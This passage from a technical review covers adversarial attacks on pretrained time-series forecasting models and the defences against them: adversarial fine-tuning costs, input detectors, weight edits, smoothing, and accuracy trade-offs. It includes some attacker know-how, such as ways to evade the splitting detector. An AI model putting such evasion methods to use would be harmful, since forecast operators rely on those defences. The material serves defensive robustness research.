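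How the results were averaged over domains also matters. Suppose in-domain fine-tuning lowers the error under attack by 5.0 on one test domain and by 0.2 on another, while out-of-domain fine-tuning lowers it by 4.5 on the first but raises it by 0.1 on the second. Out-of-domain fine-tuning then achieves 0.9 of the in-domain gain on the first domain and −0.5 on the second, for a mean of 0.2. Adding up the gains before dividing gives 4.4/5.2, or about 0.85. Someone could fairly describe that as most of the gain, even though the model became easier to attack on the second domain.

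To check the claims of Zhang and colleagues, a reader would need the following:

- The clean and attacked errors of the original, in-domain and out-of-domain versions of each model, separately for each test domain.
- The same errors for a copy that had equally long fine-tuning on unaltered data, to separate robustness from ordinary learning.
- The names of the fine-tuning and test datasets. Transfer from traffic to shop sales would be stronger evidence than transfer between two energy datasets.
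- The list of models that they fine-tuned. The gradient attack could not run on the inputs of Chronos and TabPFN-TS, so those two would have needed latent training or a modified search.
- The number of updates, the training budget, and whether the training perturbed inputs or activations.
- The attack used in testing, its number of steps, and whether they ran it afresh on each fine-tuned model.

### Work on current models

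Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments, or an adversarially fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 or Moirai 2.0, though recent preprints are easy to miss.

Achar's master's project, whose first adviser, Saptarshi Sengupta, co-wrote the LSTM study, comes closest to hardening a current model. It repairs TimesFM 2.5 without adversarial fine-tuning. The edit described earlier changes one weight matrix $W$ to $W+uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors, which is the same form as a low-rank adapter of rank 1. For an activation vector $h$, the edit adds $u(v\cdot h)$ to the layer's output. If $v$ points along the activations that the attack produces, the edit corrects those and has little effect on activations in other directions.

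The reductions in squared error that Achar reports mean that error in the units of the series falls by factors of about 10 to 29. The edit also repairs forecasts under FGSM and BIM attacks over a range of budgets, with little effect on other forecasts. However, Achar chose the edit to restore the clean forecast for an input that was already under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning searches for new perturbations after every update, so it can fix weaknesses that appear only after earlier ones are fixed. A single edit does not repeat this search, so it may not protect against an attacker who runs PGD on the edited model.

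Researchers have attacked AI weather models but do not seem to have adversarially fine-tuned any. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how to mislead one by changing measurements within their natural variation. The model computes its forecast in many steps, so the attack runs only a manageable number of them and estimates the gradient backwards through those. Standard adversarial fine-tuning would require repeating this attack for every training batch.

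## Computing cost and other defences

Generating attacks takes up most of the computation in adversarial fine-tuning, because every batch needs new ones. Zhang and colleagues claim that the method is cost-effective, and a rough count of the computation helps to assess that claim.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the forecast, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another of each. An update with $K$ attack steps therefore needs about $K+1$ of each, so ten steps require roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary update.

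This count is slightly too high. A backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, and these two jobs take about the same amount of compute. The attack needs only the first. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an attack step takes 2 and an ordinary update takes 3. Ten attack steps and an update then take 23 units, 7.7 times as much as an ordinary update.

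Measured times fit this range. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) adversarially fine-tuned several copies of a small transformer on weather, electricity and household appliance data. Their runs with ten-step attacks took 4.3 to 5.4 times as long as those with a one-step attack, compared with 5.5 times by the simple count and 4.6 by the finer one. Peak graphics memory was 1.3 to 2.6 times that of ordinary training. Their models have only about half a million parameters, and the longest run took 160 minutes on one graphics processor.

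The type of attack and the model's design also affect how much computation is needed. A latent attack halfway up the network runs only through the upper half, so ten steps take about as much computation as five ordinary ones. A model that forecasts patch by patch needs several forward passes for a long horizon, and an attack on the whole forecast must backpropagate through all of them.

### A short run compared with pretraining

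*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google trained TimesFM on 100 billion time points. Adversarial pretraining with ten attack steps would process the equivalent of 1.1 trillion time points in a single pass over those data.

Suppose a developer instead fine-tunes the finished model for 1,000 updates, each on 64 contexts of 512 readings. The run processes 33 million readings, and the attacks multiply the computation by eleven, which makes it equivalent to ordinary training on 360 million. That is about 0.4% of the computation for one ordinary pass over the pretraining data, and about one three-thousandth of that for adversarial pretraining. The attacks multiply the computation for pretraining by eleven too, so the saving comes entirely from the shorter run. Even with 300 attack steps per update, fine-tuning would take only a tenth of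 the computation for one ordinary pass.

Testing can take more compute than training. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues used 300 PGD steps at each of sixteen budgets, or 4,800 passes per context. On 1,000 contexts, that is 4.8 million passes, compared with about 700,000 for the fine-tuning run above. A study of transfer has to repeat these tests for the original, in-domain and out-of-domain versions of the model. A small laboratory can still run them, and Zhang and colleagues ran the first version's experiments on a single Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

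### One-step attacks and reused gradients

Research on image classifiers produced two well-known ways to save computation. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues used a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. They updated the weights and the perturbation together and repeated this several times on each batch, keeping the perturbation from one repeat to the next. If training repeats each batch eight times and uses an eighth as many batches, it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. In the example above, the 1,000 updates would then cover only 125 different batches.

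In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that training with FGSM, the one-step attack, from a random starting point could give image classifiers robustness comparable to that from PGD training, using about two passes per update. However, this training can collapse, with accuracy under PGD quickly falling to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. To guard against this, Wong and colleagues regularly ran PGD on a few training examples and stopped training when accuracy under PGD dropped.

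The collapse is possible because a one-step attack takes a single large step based on the slope at its starting point, and that slope may change before the limit. Suppose a forecast is too high by 0.5, and changing the latest reading by $t$ moves it by a further $16t(0.5-|t|)$. The slope at zero is positive, so a one-step attack with $\epsilon=0.5$ goes straight to $t=0.5$, where the forecast is unchanged and the error is still 0.5. At $t=0.25$, which PGD with small steps would reach, the error is 1.5. Training against the one-step attack doesn't penalise this larger error, and later updates can increase it without raising the training loss.

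It isn't clear how often this happens in forecasting models. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested each set of copies with the same kind of attack it was trained against, so their results would not show a collapse under PGD after one-step training. Their one-step attack is also unusually weak. It starts at a random point in the budget and moves each reading by only 0.02, while the budgets run from 0.1 to 0.5, so most of the perturbation is random noise. On the appliance data with $\epsilon=0.5$, the undefended model's error was 0.11 under this attack and 3.86 under PGD. Training against such a weak attack is close to noise augmentation.

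### Costs outside the training run

Fine-tuning requires data, but an operator with a new series may have little history, which is often the reason for using a pretrained model. If the gains from fine-tuning transfer to new domains, the developer could use public datasets instead. The developer may also want to mix in some of the original pretraining data to keep the model from forgetting other domains, but outsiders often can't obtain that data.

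Someone also has to check the forecasts on unaltered data, since any lost accuracy there is a separate drawback. For a model that serves many domains, checking only the fine-tuning domain is not enough.

Each new release of the model needs its own fine-tuning and tests. Weight changes computed for TimesFM 2.5 do not fit TimesFM-3, which has different weights. An operator who wants the accuracy of the latest release has to do this work or wait for someone else to do it.

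Adversarial fine-tuning takes the most computation for models with discretised inputs. For the original Chronos and TabPFN-TS, a developer could estimate the gradients with zeroth-order optimisation. On a context of 128 values, ten attack steps would then need at least 1,280 forecasts. These take as much computation as about 430 combined forward and backward passes, compared with ten passes when gradients can be computed directly. Latent training avoids this extra computation for Chronos but has the drawbacks described earlier.

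### Detecting altered inputs

A detector leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspicious contexts. Ma and colleagues' detector splits a context into shorter series, for example by taking every third reading from three different starting points, and runs the model on each. A perturbation designed for the full context tends to lose its effect on the shorter series, so their forecasts disagree. The detector rejects the context if the correlation between the forecasts is too low. The operator sets the threshold using only clean contexts, for example to reject 1% of them.

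The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works with commercial services such as TimeGPT. The table gives the ranges in the main black-box tests on three hourly energy datasets.

| Model | Clean contexts rejected | Attacked contexts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0 to 5.2% | 0 to 7.3% |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0 to 3.9% | 0 to 1.9% |
| TimeLLM | 1.0 to 7.2% | 0.9 to 8.7% |

These rates come from 66 to 134 contexts per test, so a single error changes a rate by about one percentage point. At a rejection rate of 3.9%, an operator who forecasts every hour would get nearly one false alarm a day. Each alarm also leaves the operator without a forecast, unless another model can supply one.

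The detector also caught at least 99% of attacks that used the gradients of TimesFM. But those attacks pulled the forecast towards zero, and the size of the errors suggests that the data were standardised, which would make zero the average. PGD lowered the variance explained by the forecasts from 77% to 16%, so many of them must have been nearly flat. The correlation between two nearly flat forecasts is mostly noise, which makes this kind of attack easy to detect.

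Adding the same amount to every reading would be much harder to detect. A model that standardises its context raises its forecast by that amount whether it is given the full context or a shortened one, so the two forecasts agree as closely as before. Adversarial fine-tuning would not solve this either, because a real rise in the level of the series would look identical.

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the detector can't predict how it will split the context. They tested several ways of splitting it. They also tested an attack that changes only 40% of the readings, and the detector caught it slightly more often than the standard attack. They did not test an attacker who searches for a single perturbation that works on both the full and shortened contexts. Since there are only a few natural ways to split a context, an attacker with the model's weights could search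 for one by adding up the gradients from all of them.

### Editing one weight matrix

Achar's edit requires the weights of TimesFM 2.5 and an attacked context with its clean forecast, but no training run. Achar measures the edit's side effects as a "specificity error" and reports values below 0.0015.

*Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model* (Nagabhushan, 2026), a master's project with the same first adviser as Achar's, applied the same kind of edit to the same model and electricity dataset. The edit cut the squared error by a factor of 26, compared with 96 to 860 in Achar's work. After taking the square root, which puts the error in the units of the series, the factor is about 5, compared with 10 to 29.

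The difference between the factors may exaggerate the difference between the repairs. If an attack raises the squared error to 2.6, an edit that leaves 0.1 reduces it by a factor of 26 and one that leaves 0.01 reduces it by a factor of 260, though both remove more than 96% of the error. If the projects measured error against the clean forecast, a nearly perfect repair could produce an arbitrarily large factor. A stronger attack also gives a larger factor for the same remaining error.

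Nagabhushan's tracing results cast doubt on whether there is a single best layer to edit. Causal tracing copies activations from a clean run into an attacked one, layer by layer, to find where this restores the forecast. Copying the main stream of activations restored it at nearly every layer, and copying the feed-forward activations showed only a broad peak in the upper middle of the network. Nagabhushan also tested repeated edits, which a real service would probably need.

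### Pools of varied copies

A perturbation computed for one set of weights may fail against another. *MorphStrata* makes copies of a trained model, adds random noise to one group of weights in each (the attention layers, for example), and adversarially fine-tunes every copy. For each request, it picks some of the copies at random and averages their forecasts. Because every copy is fine-tuned, this defence takes more computation than adversarially fine-tuning a single model. The whole procedure took 5.8 to 91 times as long as training one undefended model.

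The table shows the root mean squared error under PGD with $\epsilon=0.5$, on data scaled to the range 0 to 1. The simpler pool adds noise to all the weights of each copy.

| Data | Undefended model | Simpler pool | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Electricity | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| Appliances | 3.865 | 0.083 | 0.079 |

Choosing where to add the noise made little difference here. Under the one-step attack on weather data, MorphStrata did worse than the undefended model at every budget. At the largest budget, its error was 0.303, compared with 0.159 for the undefended model.

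Adversarial fine-tuning alone may explain the pools' success. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare them with an undefended model but not with a single adversarially fine-tuned copy, which would need several times less computation. They also leave testing against attacks designed for the pool to future work. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer weakly between different pretrained models, but copies of one model are much more alike, so perturbations may transfer more easily between them.

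The appliance results are also suspiciously steady. MorphStrata's error under PGD is 0.078 at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.079 at $\epsilon=0.5$, although the larger budget lets the attacker move every reading by half its full range. A model whose forecasts did not depend on its context would show the same pattern. Errors on unaltered data and for a constant forecast would help to rule this out, but the published error tables do not include them.

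### Attacked examples in the context

Models for data tables receive labelled example rows together with the row to classify. The defence in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gradually replaces those examples with adversarially perturbed ones and leaves the weights unchanged. Without a defence, these models can be vulnerable even to an attacker who has no access to them. On a loan dataset, perturbations computed on VIME, a conventional neural network, cut the accuracy of TabPFN v2 from 59.6% to 9.9% and that of TabICL, a similar model, to 8.8%.

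The defence doesn't carry over directly to forecasting because it assumes that the defender controls the examples and the attacker alters only the new row. In TabPFN-TS, the past readings serve as the labelled examples, and the rows to predict contain only information about future dates. An attacker who falsifies past readings therefore changes the examples that the defence relies on.

### Randomised smoothing

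Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the context many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and uses a percentile of the results, such as the median. It works with an existing model without retraining and, unlike the other defences here, it comes with a guarantee. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use it to protect anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour in a series. The basic bound also holds for a single forecast value. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has Euclidean length at most $r$, the median for the true context lies between the percentiles

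$$\Phi(-r/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(r/\sigma)$$

of the noisy forecasts from the altered context, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.5$ on standardised data, the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which may be close together. But an attack that moves the last 32 readings by 0.25 each has a length of 1.41. The bounds are then the 0.2nd and 99.8th percentiles, which take about 3,000 forecasts to estimate at the paper's 99.9% confidence level. If the attack moves all 128 readings by 0.25, they take about 900 million forecasts. More noise would reduce the number of forecasts needed, but it would also hide more of the real pattern in the context. The guarantee limits only how far an attack can move the smoothed forecast, which may be inaccurate even without an attack.

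The paper's main result extends the guarantee to dynamic time warping, a distance that aligns two series in time before comparing them. Under attacks based on this distance, its detectors scored up to 18.7% higher than detectors with the older guarantee. The distance suits anomaly detection better than forecasting, because a daily cycle that arrives three hours late may not be an anomaly but should still change the forecast for the next hour.

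### For whom adversarial fine-tuning is cheap

The table compares what each defence requires.

| Defence | Usable with a closed service | Work before use | Extra work per forecast | Tests on pretrained forecasting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | no | short training run | none | yes |
| Detector | yes | threshold from clean contexts | two to four shorter forecasts | TimeGPT, TimesFM, TimeLLM |
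| Rank-one edit | no | tracing and one edit | none | TimesFM 2.5, electricity only |
| Varied copies | no | several adversarial fine-tuning runs | one forecast per additional copy | none found |
| Attacked examples in context | possibly | perturbed examples | little | none found |
| Smoothing | yes | choice of noise level | often thousands of forecasts | none found |

Adversarial fine-tuning adds no computation per forecast, so it saves the most computation for operators who make many forecasts. The detector's shortened contexts together contain as many readings as the original, so checking a context takes about as much computation as one more forecast. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example takes as much computation as about 2.1 million forecasts. A utility that forecasts 10,000 meters every hour would use that much on the detector in nine days, or in ten weeks if the 4.8 million test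 passes are counted as part of fine-tuning. Someone who forecasts a single series every hour would take more than two centuries to reach even the first figure, so saving computation is not a reason for them to choose fine-tuning.

A model's developer is best placed to do this work. Google or Amazon already has the weights, pretraining data and test systems, and could fine-tune each release once for all its users. An operator who downloads the weights can afford the computing, but would also need staff to run the attacks and check the results for every domain in use.

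Customers of a closed service can't adversarially fine-tune the model. When Ma and colleagues ran their tests, TimeGPT's standard plan cost $99 a month for 10,000 calls. A check that uses three shortened contexts brings each forecast to four calls, so the plan covers 2,500 checked forecasts a month, enough to forecast three series every hour.

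## Effects on accuracy when nobody attacks

Adversarial fine-tuning can make forecasts less accurate on data that nobody has altered. For an operator who rarely faces attacks, this may matter more than the computation that fine-tuning requires. Accuracy falls partly because a less sensitive model also responds less to real changes, and partly because any fine-tuning, with or without attacks, can make a model forget some of what it learned before.

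### Separating the two losses

To tell these losses apart, a developer can fine-tune another copy of the model on the same data, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, but without attacks. The change in clean error from the original model to this control copy comes from fine-tuning itself. The remaining change, from the control to the adversarially fine-tuned copy, comes from lower sensitivity.

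The table adds two control copies to the invented errors on sales data from the earlier transfer example.

| Model | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on sales | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on sales | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on electricity | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on electricity | 0.45 | 0.80 |

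Adversarial fine-tuning on sales data lowers the clean error from the original model's 0.40 to 0.25, which is still 0.03 higher than the control's error. Adversarial fine-tuning on electricity data raises the clean error on sales by 0.05, of which 0.03 comes from forgetting and 0.02 from lower sensitivity. A lower learning rate may reduce the forgetting, and a smaller perturbation budget reduces the error caused by lower sensitivity.

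The separation is not exact because attacked contexts produce larger losses and usually larger gradients. Plain gradient descent may therefore move the weights further in the same number of steps and cause more forgetting. This is less likely with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size.

### The argument that robustness and accuracy conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.03, each is nearly useless alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker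 who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

Every other classifier faces the same conflict. When the strong feature is right, the attack makes a +1 input look exactly like an unaltered −1 input whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels the attacked input correctly must mislabel the unaltered one. Such attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the unaltered inputs they resemble (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of error on unaltered data allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can't exceed 19% under attack, even with unlimited training data.

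Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when the set was larger. With few images, the perturbed images worked as extra training data. This might explain why some of the small forecasters described earlier became more accurate after adversarial training, though nobody can be sure without control models.

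Even among image classifiers that never underwent adversarial training, the more accurate ones tend to be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers and fits a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. On that curve, the perturbation needed at 80% accuracy is about two thirds smaller than at 60%. Telling similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, requires sensitivity to small details that an attacker can also change.

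### Better training and more data

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker could push across a decision boundary. In their toy example, the labels alternate in stripes as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that gets every unaltered input right fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

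The training method TRADES minimises the loss on clean inputs plus a penalty on the difference between the predictions for clean and attacked inputs. For a forecaster, this means training the attacked forecast to match the model's own clean forecast, and the clean forecast to match the true future. TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under white-box attacks, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences. Better training can therefore improve robustness, though these two figures don't show how much accuracy the model loses on clean inputs.

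More data can also help preserve accuracy. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) labels additional unlabelled inputs with a model trained without attacks, then trains the robust model to match those labels on both clean and attacked versions of the inputs. A forecaster doesn't need such labels, but the same technique could help keep its forecasts in other domains close to the original model's.

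These remedies work best when the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from limited data or weak training. They can't remove a conflict that is inherent in the data distribution, as in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

### Why forecasting is harder

An image classifier can be both accurate and robust if its classes are far enough apart. A forecaster has no such margin, because any shift in its forecast can add to the error. A model that responds less to a false jump in the latest reading also responds less to a real one.

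A simple series shows the cost. Suppose the readings are standardised and the next reading equals 0.9 times the latest one plus normally distributed noise. The forecast is $w$ times the latest reading, and an attacker can shift that reading by up to $\epsilon$. From the earlier linear formula, the average squared error under attack is

$$s^2+2\epsilon w s\sqrt{2/\pi}+\epsilon^2w^2,\qquad s^2=(0.9-w)^2+0.19,$$

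where $s^2$ is the average squared error on clean data. Without attacks, the best weight is 0.9. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the best weight under attack is about 0.65.

| Weight | Clean squared error | Attacked squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.706 |
| 0.65 | 0.253 | 0.619 |

The lower weight raises the clean error by 33% and reduces the attacked error by only 12%. More data would not help, since 0.9 is already exactly the right weight for this series. The lower weight reduces accuracy most after large movements. If the latest reading really jumps to two standard deviations above the mean, the forecast with the lower weight is 1.3, while the next reading will be 1.8 on average.

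Real series contain more information than a single reading, so a large model may find ways to be robust at a lower price.

An average loss of accuracy across several domains can be misleading, because error on unaltered data can differ widely between domains. When Zhang and colleagues tested TimesFM on unaltered data, its normalised error was 0.02 for US births and 0.91 for cloud monitoring. A rise of 0.02 would double the error for births but increase the error for cloud monitoring by only about 2%.

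### Seven ways to fine-tune an image classifier

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning*, by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), tracks accuracy and robustness throughout ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, with seven strategies on five datasets. At intervals they attacked it with PGD, allowing each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. They used a sixth dataset to test accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. All the models were image classifiers, and none was trained on attacked inputs.

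Accuracy under attack at first rose with ordinary accuracy, then fell as fine-tuning continued. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, four of the strategies reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of fine-tuning.

Strategies were compared by plotting each saved version's accuracy with and without attacks, then keeping the versions that no other version beat on both. These points form a trade-off curve, and a larger area under it means a better balance between the two.

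| Strategy | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | compressed added modules | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | factors that rescale activations | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | low-rank changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
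| Adapter | small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | final layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | all parameters | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the two simpler datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter did best on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that updating information-rich layers, such as those around attention, works better on harder tasks. The table supports this only weakly. BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets, while LoRA and Adapter, which also work in or around the attention layers, did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256.

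On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pretraining data, robustness changed little as accuracy rose. On the three harder datasets, robustness fell steeply over the last ten percentage points of accuracy gain. If forecasting models behave similarly, a developer should compare the adversarially fine-tuned model with the control at several points, because the control's robustness also changes during training.

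For the out-of-distribution test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested it on unaltered images in other styles. Accuracy on the other styles rose early and then levelled off, without the steady fall seen under attack. It peaked at 73% on average for full fine-tuning and 61% for linear probing. This is reassuring about clean accuracy, but less so for forecasters, because the image model had to learn its classification task during fine-tuning, whereas a pretrained forecaster can already forecast other domains and so has more existing accuracy to lose. The test also doesn't show whether resistance to attacks carries over to other styles, because nobody attacked those images.

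### Forgetting in pretrained forecasters

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time Series Foundation Models Susceptible to Catastrophic Forgetting?*, fine-tuned TimesFM on one artificial dataset and then another. Each dataset is a sum of sine waves with 2,688 half-hourly values. The table shows the mean absolute error for a pair of simple datasets, D1 and D2, after five passes over each.

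| Learning rate | D1 after training on D1 | D2 after training on D1 | D1 after training on both | D2 after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

At the highest learning rate, training on D2 raised the error on D1 more than tenfold. A rate a hundred times lower gave smaller errors on both datasets, so this pair doesn't force the dilemma Karaouli and colleagues describe between learning new data and remembering old data. A harder pair, in which each dataset had ten waves of unrelated periods, showed a conflict. At a rate of 0.00001, training on the new dataset reduced its error to 0.39 but raised the error on the old one from 0.49 to 0.62. At 0.000001, the error on the old dataset stayed at 0.49, but the error on the new one only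 fell to 0.48.

The errors on D2 after training on D1 alone are the most relevant to out-of-domain use, because the model had not yet trained on D2. The error was 0.32 at the lowest learning rate, which should be close to the original model's error because the weights barely move at that rate. At the highest rate the error was four times as large, so fine-tuning on one simple pattern had damaged an ability the model had from pretraining. The study's main measure of forgetting doesn't capture this damage, because it compares errors only on data from earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

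A later version of the study adds Chronos, SamFormer (a small model trained from scratch), and four real energy datasets. The models trained first on residential data, then on photovoltaic, industrial and wind data. The table shows root mean squared error on the residential data.

| Model | After residential data | After all four | After all four, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.0 | 1.82 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
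| Chronos-base | 1.83 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| Chronos-small | 1.87 | 2.82 | 1.79 |
| SamFormer | 1.66 | 2.69 | 1.75 |

Without replay, the error rose by 36 to 62%, even though all four datasets come from the energy sector. Replay removed nearly all of this increase. The replay method, Dark Experience Replay, stores some earlier contexts with the model's outputs for them and penalises the model if its outputs for those contexts change. A developer without access to the pretraining data could store public series from many domains with the original model's forecasts and use them in the same way during adversarial fine-tuning. Karaouli and colleagues did not train on attacked inputs, so their results measure forgetting but not the accuracy lost by making a model less sensitive to changes in its input.

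### Forecast intervals

A model can keep its point forecasts accurate and still give misleading intervals. Intervals are well calibrated if, for example, 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained forecasting models and found them better calibrated than two baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident. Fine-tuning may not preserve this calibration.

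Adversarial fine-tuning on quantiles would tend to make the intervals too wide. In the earlier example with $w=0.65$, the clean forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.50, so an 80% interval should extend 0.64 on either side of the forecast. The attacker can add 0.325 to the error, so training on attacked inputs widens the interval to 0.97 on either side, which contains about 95% of outcomes when nobody attacks. A shop that stocks up to the top of that interval would regularly overstock.

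### When the defence lowers the average error

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the clean errors before and after adversarial fine-tuning, $A_0$ and $A_1$ the attacked errors, and $q$ the share of inputs that an attacker alters. The average error is $(1-q)C+qA$. If the defence raises the clean error and lowers the attacked error, it lowers the average when $q$ exceeds

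$$q^{*}=\frac{C_1-C_0}{(C_1-C_0)+(A_0-A_1)}.$$

In the sales example, adversarial fine-tuning on electricity data raises the clean error by 0.05 and lowers the attacked error by 0.20, so the threshold $q^*$ is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Adversarial fine-tuning on sales data lowers both errors relative to the original model, but an operator with sales data could also choose ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the adversarial version raises the clean error by 0.03 and lowers the attacked error by 0.40, so $q^*$ is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%.

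The threshold depends heavily on how vulnerable the undefended model is. On the electricity data, a defence that cut TimesFM's attacked error from about 7.6 to 2.0 and raised its clean error from 0.27 to 0.30 would be worthwhile once 0.5% of inputs were attacked. A week-long attack on one meter would exceed that threshold for the meter, since it affects 1.9% of the meter's forecasts for the year. For UniTS, a defence that cut the attacked error from 0.33 to 0.29 and raised the clean error from 0.28 to 0.29 would have a threshold of 20%.

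The calculation treats errors of the same size as equally harmful whenever they occur. If errors during an attack cost ten times as much as those at other times, perhaps because the attacker waits for peak prices, the threshold in the sales example falls from 20% to 2.4%.

Training only on attacked inputs suits a model to conditions in which every input is under attack. In the single-reading example, a weight of 0.65 is better than 0.9 only if more than 42% of inputs are under attack. The mixed loss, which gives the attacked loss a weight of $\lambda$, equals the average loss in use when $\lambda=q$, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs under attack. When 5% of inputs are under attack, the best weight in the example is about 0.88, which raises the clean squared error by only 0.2% but also reduces the attacked error by only 2%.

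An operator could also keep both versions and use the robust one only when a detector flags the context. Suppose 1% of contexts are under attack, and the detector flags 95% of those and 3% of the rest. About 24% of flagged contexts would then be under attack, enough to justify using the robust model even with a 20% threshold. However, attacks that the detector misses would still reach the original model.

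## Why robustness may or may not transfer between domains

Fine-tuning on electricity data can protect sales forecasts only if three claims hold:

1. Part of the model's weakness lies in weights that it uses for every domain.
2. Adversarial fine-tuning makes those weights less sensitive, instead of teaching the model something that helps only on the fine-tuning data.
3. The lower sensitivity persists on contexts unlike the fine-tuning data.

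Zhang and colleagues report out-of-domain gains, which suggest that all three claims hold to some degree but don't show which one fails when transfer is poor.

### Whether domains share a weakness

Attacks on undefended models provide the best evidence of a weakness shared across datasets. Under PGD, TimesFM had a far higher RED on every dataset than any other model had on any dataset. The model therefore affected RED far more than the dataset did, as one would expect if TimesFM has a flaw in weights it uses for every dataset.

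However, a model can be weak everywhere for different reasons. Training may leave one set of weights vulnerable on electricity and another on sales, and the scores would look much the same. The results for UniTS and TimeMoE fit this explanation better. Under both PGD and SimBA, TimeMoE had its highest RED on the births data, and UniTS had its lowest. UniTS was most vulnerable on shop sales, where TimeMoE had its second-lowest RED under PGD. If each model had a single weakness that affected all domains, roughly the same datasets should have been hard to defend for both. Differences in clean error explain some of the variation, because RED divides by it, but probably not a complete reversal.

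A simple experiment could test the claim for TimesFM. Achar's edit to one weight matrix repaired attacked electricity forecasts. If that edit, unchanged, also repaired attacked sales forecasts, the two domains would share at least that weakness.

### What a model learns from one domain

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) gives an example in which the second claim fails completely. The example is a family of classification tasks with labels +1 and −1. In each task, one feature equals the label exactly, and every other feature lies between zero and a small value λ in the direction of the label. The reliable feature differs from task to task.

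Suppose there are 20 features and λ is 0.1. Ordinary training on one task gives every feature the same weight, so the average score for the correct label is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. An attacker who can change each feature by ε can lower this average by 20ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.0975, whichever task the classifier faces.

Adversarial training on one task makes the classifier rely only on that task's reliable feature. The classifier then withstands any perturbation of size ε below 1 on that task. On the other 19 tasks, the same feature averages only 0.05, so a perturbation of ε = 0.05 is enough to cancel it. This training roughly halves the classifier's resistance to perturbations on those 19 tasks.

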